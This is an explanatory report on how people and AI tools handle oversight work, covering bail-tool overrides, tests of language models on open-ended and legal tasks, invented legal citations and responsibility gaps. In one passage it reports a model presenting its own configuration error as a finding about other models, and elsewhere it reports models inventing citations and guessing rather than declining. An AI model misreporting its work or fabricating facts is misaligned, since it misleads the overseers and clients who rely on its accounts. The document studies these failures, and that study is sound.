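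A judge might override the tool only because she is stricter, which would not make her a worse predictor. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Some of those 80 had gone to jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the researchers could estimate that behaviour from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

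On average, the judges' overrides of the tool added 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10%, about six judges, were both more accurate and fairer than the tool.

These six or so judges were no more experienced than the rest and had similar demographics and politics, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They differed in how they used information the tool left out. In a survey, they gave much more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The successful judges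 were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of setting a sum of money.

The other judges overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore better evidence about an analyst who clears alerts from a screen than about a reviewer who spends two days with a product team. The researchers describe their evidence on why some judges did better as suggestive.

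A child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and for a time a glitch made it show some incorrect scores. Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) found that call workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The workers had heard the caller's account, which the tool had not used, and this gave them some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

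People may also follow a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice has less to fear if the release goes badly. Fear of voters also seems to matter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova et al., 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, and that misconduct hardly changed.

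### When an override helps

Meehl described the ideal override in his 1954 book. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula, because the broken leg is clearly relevant and the formula doesn't include it. An override is likely to help when the person knows a relevant fact that the formula omits and gives it the right weight. Most of the bail judges had extra information but used it badly.

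If wrongly overriding a tool is as harmful as wrongly following it, an override helps only when the tool is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and gets 90 right. A reviewer who overrides 18 of them at random will, on average, spoil about 16 right answers and correct about two wrong ones, leaving about 76 right. Another reviewer overrides only eight, each because of a fact the tool lacked, and the tool was wrong in six of them. She spoils two answers and corrects six, leaving 94 right.

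A reviewer can override the tool with less confidence when the error she would prevent is much worse than the one she risks. If releasing a harmful feature does ten times as much damage as delaying a harmless one, she should stop a release the tool would allow when the chance that the tool is wrong exceeds one in eleven. Her hunch doesn't have to be very reliable, but it has to be better than chance. Otherwise, she could just lower the tool's threshold for stopping releases.

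Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits everyone. A court could let its best judges overrule the tool and train or restrict the others, but it would have to know which judges are best. The researchers had at least 100 cases for every judge. A privacy team with four reviewers and thirty disputed features a year would take far longer to collect that many for each reviewer. It would also never learn what a blocked feature would have done, just as nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

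A team can ask reviewers to write down the fact that led to each override. If the same fact keeps coming up, such as a product's popularity with children, the company can add it to the tool.

### What current models can and cannot judge

The bail tool was primitive by the standards of 2026. It added up points and did not use the notes on homelessness and mental illness in the same report. A language model can process those notes, so a modern tool would have some of the information that helped the best judges, though it might not give that information the right weight.

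The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own open-ended work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had one attempt, no human help and about the same background information as a new employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have sent every piece of work back.

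The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models' abilities. A compliance tool that made the same mistake might report that a branch had no suspicious payments when the branch's data had failed to load.

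In Epoch's next round, in November, there was again no model that met its standard on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. General benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to which model a company should trust with open-ended work. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in any system meant to review others' work.

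Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and had early access to Fable 5.2, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still sees areas where it falls well short of people, but says that simple errors and invented facts no longer explain them. The two accounts are compatible, although Mollick judged the model from his own use and Epoch marked the work against fixed criteria. If the remaining faults are subtle, a supervisor will find them harder to spot.

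*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of high-quality papers that were not yet public. The papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. Open-ended research remained difficult for the agents, but the researchers describe the findings as tentative and plan to test a larger sample.

None of these tests involved oversight work. Bretton AI's test on money-laundering alerts comes closer, and even the best model failed more than half of the investigations. Such scores can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's best result on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% in under six weeks, if the two rounds are comparable, and Epoch already uses AI to make some of its basic charts. A company that keeps a task with its staff only because models fail at it today should retest the models within months.

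### What better tools would leave open

Some of the difficulties in this section come from weak tools. Models will probably get better at identifying unusual cases or predicting how a stranger might abuse a map, and they may already do so more consistently than a tired reviewer. A company can also partly address missing information by connecting a tool to more of its records or letting it send questions to the product team.

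Hart's toy car is a different kind of problem. If the company has never decided how much risk to teenagers it will accept for the sake of a more popular map, there is no answer for a better model to find. It could use managers' past decisions to estimate what they would say, but those decisions may conflict, or date from before the app had young users. It could also propose a balance and argue for it well, though somebody with authority over the product would still have to adopt it, as they would a consultant's advice.

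More accurate prediction doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a future model correctly forecast that the map would lead to three cases of stalking and two million extra meetings between friends. The reviewer would have far better facts than she has now, but two reasonable people could still disagree about whether to release the map. No later event would prove one of them right, so researchers couldn't score the model against the reviewer as they scored the bail tool against the judges.

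When a reviewer allows a seizure alert despite a ban on location sharing, she decides one case, and a colleague can refuse to treat it as a precedent. If a tool makes the same exception and applies it to every similar feature from then on, it has in effect rewritten the ban. The managers who approved the ban would then have to decide whether to accept the new version.

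## Legal expertise and what language models do with law

The managers who banned location sharing for under-18s can amend the ban when it blocks a seizure alert, but they can't amend the GDPR. When a rule comes from a legislature, someone has to work out what it requires of the company, usually a lawyer or an officer with legal training.

### What a lawyer adds

A lawyer is often most useful before anyone has asked a legal question. The team behind the location map may be thinking only about the rules on children. Although nothing on the release form would prompt it, a lawyer who looks at the design might notice that a dot at the same mosque every Friday reveals a user's religion, and that the GDPR has stricter rules for such data.

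She also has to interpret provisions that don't clearly settle the case. For example, the words "compelling reason" in Britain's children's code don't establish whether a livelier map counts as one. She reads the regulator's guidance and past enforcement cases and considers what the provision is for. Then she estimates what the regulator would do, because a respectable argument may still fail if the regulator has just fined a competitor over teenagers' accounts.

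An organisation's lawyer sometimes has to advise that a profitable plan is illegal. That advice helps only if managers act on it. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt, an automated scheme to reclaim welfare payments, despite internal legal advice against its method.

Lawyers who give this advice have duties that most of their colleagues don't. Most US states base these duties on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). A lawyer must be competent, which means knowing the relevant law and preparing thoroughly. If she manages junior lawyers or assistants, she must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their work follows the same rules. She must not help a client do something she knows to be a crime or a fraud, and she may have to report a serious violation to the board.

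The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the opinion requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on using these tools, and how much checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer can lose her licence for breaking professional rules, which gives her a personal reason to refuse requests that would break them. The lawyer who uses software remains responsible for checking its work, because the software has no licence to lose.

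Legal privilege also sets a lawyer's advice apart, because it generally lets a client withhold from courts and regulators confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice. A product manager can therefore admit to the company's lawyer that she never tested the map with teenagers, and the lawyer can advise on the real facts. The privilege belongs to the company, and it doesn't cover the facts themselves or plans to commit a crime. In EU competition investigations, it doesn't cover advice from in-house lawyers either. If the product manager asks a chatbot on her own instead, no lawyer is involved, and the company may have to hand over the exchange.

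### A war-crimes appeal

The most detailed tests of how language models apply the law are repeats of experiments first run on judges. In one such experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, and later gave it to 91 law students. The defendant was a military commander who had supplied an army that attacked civilians. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

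Half the judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction by making this proof unnecessary, and the other half received one that required it. The researchers also varied the commander's character, which had little to do with the legal question. In one version he regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal.

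In *Judge AI* (2026, first online in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four versions. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, the model upheld the conviction every time, compared with 91% of the time for students and 40% for judges. Overall, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the defendant who ridiculed the tribunal than that of the remorseful one, while the defendant's character made little difference to the model or the students. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

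The model and the students were what legal theorists call formalists, who decide on rules and precedents alone, while the judges were realists, who also consider whether the outcome is fair or sensible.

Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but it still treated the defendant's remorse as irrelevant. Told to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule it was applying. When asked how 25 judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case, although the share of real judges who did so ranged from 40% to 100%.

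The experiment has weaknesses. With only 31 judges, a few unusual votes matter a lot. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so judges could depart from it without breaking any rule. GPT-4o could not process the whole file, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. When Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings, 12 of 14 repetitions still produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models did respond to the defendant's character, though not always in the same direction.

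### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated a second experiment, which involved a more ordinary dispute, using a newer model, GPT-5. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages after a car accident. The injured passenger's damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. In the case file, Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both the driver and the passenger lived in the other.

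Some of the judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which uses a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident, since an influential summary of US law and two South Dakota decisions support that reading. They counted an answer as correct if it named the right state under the rule or their reading of the standard, whatever the judge's reasons.

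| Court and facts | Answer defined as correct | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| All cases | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

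The judges' 52% accuracy depends heavily on the South Dakota cases. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the correct answer, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the other 26 judges were all wrong. The standard lists several connections to weigh, including the place of the injury, and the materials in the file allow for exceptions. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, car hire and medical treatment all took place there, which is at least arguable.

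However, 14 of the 26 made a plain mistake. They wrote that the parties lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident, but only the parties' homes at the time of the accident count.

Other judges may have wanted to avoid the cap. By the experimenters' definition, 28 of the 61 judges should have applied it, but only 19 did. Two judges in the Wyoming cases openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid it. The sample is too small to prove a general dislike of caps, though a judge who has just read about a disfigured passenger might well want her to receive full compensation.

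Google's Gemini 3 Pro also gave the defined answer every time. Older models did worse. GPT-4.1, for example, was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always chose the law of the parties' home state. A company that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have missed this error.

### When law and justice conflict

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same tendency on a larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with short invented cases and about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the fairness of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents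 changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do.

These results suggest that the wording of an instruction can affect the answer more than it should. A compliance department may get a rigid answer if it tells its tool to "apply the policy", and an answer with little basis in the policy if it asks for "a fair outcome". An experienced colleague would consider both the policy and fairness in response to either request.

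Katz found a similar difference in contract disputes. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up a contractual right, or shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

More recent models seem better at finding a balance. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests whether models apply a rule too rigidly or depart from it without legal grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closest to the reference judgment in about 94% of cases. It was too rigid in 5.5% and departed without grounds in under 1%. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B erred more often in the other direction, departing without grounds in 30% of cases and applying the rule too rigidly in 15%. If lawyers would dispute the reference judgments, these scores have the same weakness as the South Dakota results.

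### Whether oversight needs a formalist

A compliance officer has less freedom than a judge. A regulator would not let her set aside a sanctions list because a customer has a sick relative. Much of her work is applying the same requirement to thousands of people who will compare their treatment. For this work, a tool that gives everyone the same answer looks like an improvement on judges who were influenced by a defendant's manners.

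Research on sentencing also supports the case for consistency. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This shows that the models were consistent, but closeness to the average is a weak measure of a good sentence, because a judge who gives an unusual sentence to an unusual offender also departs from the average.

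A buyer also cannot assume that a model will answer consistently. *Silicon Formalism* cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) in which some older models gave different answers to the same legal question in up to half of cases.

The opposing argument is that legal skill includes knowing when not to apply a rule as written. Posner and Saran argue that judges who adapt a statute to real disputes can prevent absurd results and help keep public confidence in the courts. They also point out that GPT-4o decided cases as the students did. Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, which the law school reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

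The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the judges had good reasons for departing from the law, but in the accident case many were wrong about where the driver lived. Students may be better than professionals at following a precedent even if they are worse judges overall.

Applying the law rigidly causes a different problem when a lawyer has to predict what a court will do. Suppose the driver's insurer asks how much to set aside for a South Dakota case in which both parties lived in Kansas. A lawyer who relied on GPT-5's answer would say $250,000. Of the 23 judges who decided this version, 17 chose Nebraska law, which would have cost the insurer $750,000, so the average award would have been about $620,000. In real cases, judges have clerks and more than 50 minutes, and higher courts can correct them, so the average might be lower. But a lawyer who expects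 every judge to apply the law as the textbook describes it will sometimes give advice that costs the client money.

In oversight work, the choice between the two readings therefore depends on the provision. The company needs to apply a firm requirement, such as a ban on serving listed people, consistently. But when the law uses a standard, such as "compelling reason", someone has to take a position on what the law is for and how the regulator will see it. A formalist answer can hide the fact that someone made a choice.

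Posner and Saran share some of these doubts about their own results. They write that there may be no way to know whether the model or the judges made the better decisions. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they published a summary of their work written by Anthropic's Claude. Where Claude suggested that AI could be valuable in cases that call for applying rules strictly, they added in brackets that they were "skeptical that there are many such cases". In his lecture, Posner questioned whether the reasons a model gives actually produced its decision. He also argued that models learn law from published opinions, which leave out some of the judges' real motives.

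Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to courts using language models as evidence of what ordinary people mean by a word. One US appeals judge, for example, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Some judges and scholars support this use because they hope it will make rulings less subjective. Pruss and Allen reply that inferring ordinary meaning still takes discretionary choices, and that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement. They add that crowdsourcing the meaning of law has no democratic legitimacy.

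The method is doubtful even as a measure of ordinary usage. Harvard Law School describes a project in which a researcher named Chen ran more than 800,000 queries on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that the models don't currently interpret texts as people do.

Pruss and Allen's objection also applies if a compliance officer asks a model whether a livelier map is a compelling reason. The answer is a value judgement, even though it looks like a finding about language.

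### Invented citations

The experiments supplied the models with real cases, but when lawyers use a model for research, it may cite cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up and then misled the court about it, and a New York federal judge fined them $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, has collected decisions in such cases since April 2025. His database held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

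Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The count covers only court decisions that discuss the problem, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. It also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. The largest was in an Oregon case in which the court found that lawyers had tried to cover up fake citations by deleting them and leaving the legal claims in place. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.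 It noted that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't consider the total very high. Courts often rule months after a filing, so the recent figures may also reflect changes in lawyers' habits since the early cases.

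Tools made for lawyers still carry this risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Current tools are probably better, but in April 2026 another appeals court dealt with a faulty brief from a lawyer who had used one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel.

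Fake cases are also the easiest legal errors to detect, since a program can check each citation against a database. Hicks describes errors that pass this check. A model may cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned, or concede an argument that the client needed. Catching the first error requires someone to read the case, and catching the last requires a lawyer who knows what the client wants.

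### How often models guess

Inventing a citation is one example of a model's more general habit of making a plausible guess when it doesn't know something, instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this with questions on more than 40 topics that models have to answer from memory. The firm calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

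The rate varies widely among the leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions will give about 18 false answers if its rate is 59%, and about one if its rate is 4%.

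A model that declined every question would score zero, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. The test also measures memory, and a legal tool that can search statutes and judgments has less need to guess. The rate still matters to a lawyer choosing a tool, because she can research a question the tool declines but may not realise that a confident answer needs checking.

### From the vignette to the file

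GPT-5 earned its perfect score on a problem that other people had already organised, and it only had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska. A judge had established the facts, and two lawyers had identified the dispute, found the relevant cases and argued each side.

For the location map, the reviewer has only the product team's own documents, and nobody has argued the other side. She has to find out whether the map will be available in Germany and how the company knows a user's age. She also has to discover that the map raises a legal question about religion. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list choosing the right legal framework across jurisdictions among the main difficulties for AI in judicial decisions. In the accident case, the file had narrowed that choice to two states.

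Models do less well on tests that include this preparatory work. Even the best model failed most of Bretton AI's money-laundering investigations, for example. These tested banking rules, not law in general, but they are closer to an oversight file than the accident case is.

The accident file was also out of date. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part, and Posner and Saran kept the old materials to compare results. When they asked GPT-5 whether Kansas had a cap, it followed the file and answered yes every time. That was right for the experiment, but in a real case it would have cost the passenger $500,000 whenever Kansas law applied, unless someone had checked that the cap was still in force.

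A company can test for this before it relies on a tool. It can take closed cases and give the tool only the documents that were on file when each case arrived, without the lawyer's memo. Its lawyers can then check whether the tool identifies the same legal questions they did and notices a law that has since changed. The lawyers will disagree about some of the answers, and those cases are worth keeping separate because a score on them would mostly measure which lawyer the tool agreed with.

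## Moral responsibility for oversight decisions

Suppose the company tests a language model on closed cases, finds it accurate enough and lets it decide which features can be released. The tool processes the documents for the location map, misses the line that makes friends of friends the default audience, and approves the release. Two months later, a man uses the map to follow a 15-year-old home from school and attacks her. Her parents want to know who at the company is responsible. The company could have named the person who approved the map before it had the tool.

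### What "responsible" can mean

H. L. A. Hart invented a sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, because he caused it. At least five meanings of the word matter in the case of the map.

| Meaning | Who it fits |
|---|---|
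| Causing the harm | The attacker, the team that chose the default audience, and the tool that cleared it |
| Holding the role | The chief privacy officer, whose job is to keep such features from reaching users |
| Being liable | Probably the company, which may owe the family money |
| Being blameworthy | The attacker, and anyone at the company who was careless |
| Being answerable | Whoever has to give the parents reasons and can lose her job over them |

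One person can fit some of these descriptions without fitting the others. A storm can cause a shipwreck without deserving blame for it, and software can cause harm in the same way. If the chief privacy officer left the week after the release, her successor would have to answer the parents' questions despite having had no part in the decision. A person can also be liable without being to blame. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) uses "moral liability" for a moral duty to compensate someone for damage, which he distinguishes from both blame and what the law requires.

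### The argument for a responsibility gap

The attacker is undoubtedly guilty, but the parents also asked about the company. The best-known argument that nobody there may be to blame is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The version below spells out one step that Matthias left mostly implicit.

1. People are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
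2. Ordinary machines leave someone with that control. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do, or fully check what it has learned.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over it.
5. The machine itself can't be responsible.
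6. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will reduce average waiting times in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

Matthias also considered having an expert check every output. He discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, and pointed out that nobody would need the program if every machine came with an expert. A company that buys a compliance tool because it can't afford enough reviewers has the same problem.

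Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war and explained why the machine itself can't be held responsible. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict its choices. The commander sent it out but didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow added that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

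Sparrow expected human approval to delay the problem only temporarily, because armies would drop the approval step once battles moved too fast for people. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. A privacy officer who sees only the tool's summary of a design document relies on the tool in a similar way, since she can't object to a default audience that the summary leaves out.

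The argument fits a compliance tool less well than it fits a weapon. Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning during use, but suppliers usually fix a language model's parameters before customers get it. The company can therefore test the version it will run, although the results don't guarantee how the model will handle a new document. A bigger difference is that the company had three weeks before the release, and someone could have read the document in an hour. The company chose to give up that control and can be asked why.

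### Responsibility for taking the risk

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers into fatalists, who think the gap can't be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. Several deflationists start from the decision to use the machine.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied to Sparrow in 2019 that a commander controls more than Sparrow allowed. The commander doesn't control which target the weapon hits, but he controls whether anyone faces the risk, because the weapon hits nothing unless he sends it out. Himmelreich compares him to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to an injured climber in dangerous conditions. If the climber and a ranger die, the head of the team has to answer for the decision to attempt the rescue, even if it was right and nobody should blame her.

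By this reasoning, the chief privacy officer is answerable for letting the tool clear features when she knew it would sometimes be wrong. If the tests showed that it missed two in every 100 harmful features, and the company's teams propose about 50 harmful features a year, then she accepted roughly one release of a harmful feature a year.

Matthias anticipated this kind of reply in a footnote, where he wrote that a statistic about how reliably lifts work doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. He and Himmelreich disagree about what needs explaining. The officer may have nothing to tell the parents about why the tool passed over that one line, but she has a great deal to explain about why she adopted a system that would let through a feature like this about once a year. The second explanation may be little comfort to these parents, but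 it is probably more useful to other families because the company can change its policy.

Königs imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the dangers, and it injures bystanders. Because she was careless, she is plainly to blame for the injuries, however unpredictable the vehicle was. He concludes that responsibility gaps can arise only where people acted with reasonable care and meant no harm, and he challenges those who believe in these gaps to describe such a case.

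In the map example, the tool cleared a feature for teenagers after overlooking the line about friends of friends. If the company had never tested the tool on features for teenagers, the officer was careless and deserves blame. But she may have tested it on hundreds of old features, had colleagues read a random sample of what it cleared, and acted on what they found. A human reviewer who skipped the line might have been careless, and the parents could have blamed her. When the tool makes the same mistake even though the people who chose it took proper care, no one deserves that blame.

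Königs would say that a gap of this kind does little harm. Careless companies still deserve blame, so companies have a reason to take care, and it may be fair to make a company pay even when nobody in it was at fault. This reply is persuasive as long as outsiders can tell the careful company from the careless one. To do so, they need the test results, the sample and a record of what the officer did about them. If a careless company kept none of these, outsiders couldn't tell its carelessness from bad luck.

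Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describing responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) summarises Tigard's case as a dilemma: either we can trace the harm to a person, who is then responsible, or we can't, and it makes no sense to demand that someone be responsible. The second half seems hasty, because in the careful version of the story the parents can still reasonably demand an explanation and a change to the map, even though they may have no one to blame.

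*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, lists four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision to the people it affects, no public body that explains itself to citizens, or nobody aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. The last gap matters most to an oversight function because its purpose is to prevent harm. If everyone at the company assumes that the tool is monitoring for dangers to teenagers, this gap exists before anyone gets hurt.

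### Answering without fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that take too many small steps for anyone to approve each one. Before such an agent starts, the person in charge sets its rules, its values and the conditions under which it must call a human. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises them. They hold that she owes an explanation if the agent does harm, whether or not she was at fault, because she had this chance to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability".

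In the case of the map, the officer would owe the parents an account of how she tested the tool, what she knew about its errors and what she will change, but she wouldn't have to admit to a fault that wasn't hers. A company could announce this arrangement before anything goes wrong. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. An officer's signature under the tool's decisions could be such a declaration. It would give the parents someone to question, but it would not give the officer more time, information or authority.

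### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are an advantage, though most writers treat them as defects. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will wrong somebody whatever she does. She may deceive herself that the choice was easy, make it and live with the guilt, or hand both the choice and the guilt to someone else. A machine feels no guilt, so letting it choose can spare everyone that burden, provided that people don't then look for someone to blame.

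Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take the moral trade-off into account. It doesn't cover the tool that cleared the map, because overlooking a fact is an ordinary mistake, not a tragic choice. The argument would come closer to applying if the tool had found the default audience and weighed a few cases of stalking against two million meetings between friends. But even then, the company could have turned sharing off for teenagers and released the map to everyone else, an option the doctor with one ventilator doesn't have.

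Companies might call their choices tragic to avoid blame. Danaher discusses this risk as "agency laundering", Rubel and colleagues' term for hiding one's own responsibility by handing a decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories and pointed to the complexity of its algorithm. Danaher answers that organisations should have to debate openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and that social insurance could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. For an oversight department's decisions, the organisation that calls a choice tragic would often profit from the release, so it should not make that judgement alone.

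Danaher also disagrees with Ezio Di Nucci, who thinks that delegating a choice removes none of the responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, Di Nucci holds them as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher thinks this ignores the distance between choosing a fair arbitrator and making the arbitrator's decision. His point is stronger when the arbitrator is independent, but the managers can choose the machine, set its priorities and run it again if they dislike the answer.

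### Many hands

Königs keeps his example simple by having one engineer design, build, program and operate the vehicle. No one at the social media company had such a large role. The supplier's engineers trained the model, and a purchasing manager chose the cheaper version. An analyst tested it on 200 old features, none of which involved location. The chief privacy officer read the results and approved the model. The designer put the default audience near the end of the document, and an executive cut the review team from 12 people to one. Several of these decisions look reasonable on their own, and together they led to the release.

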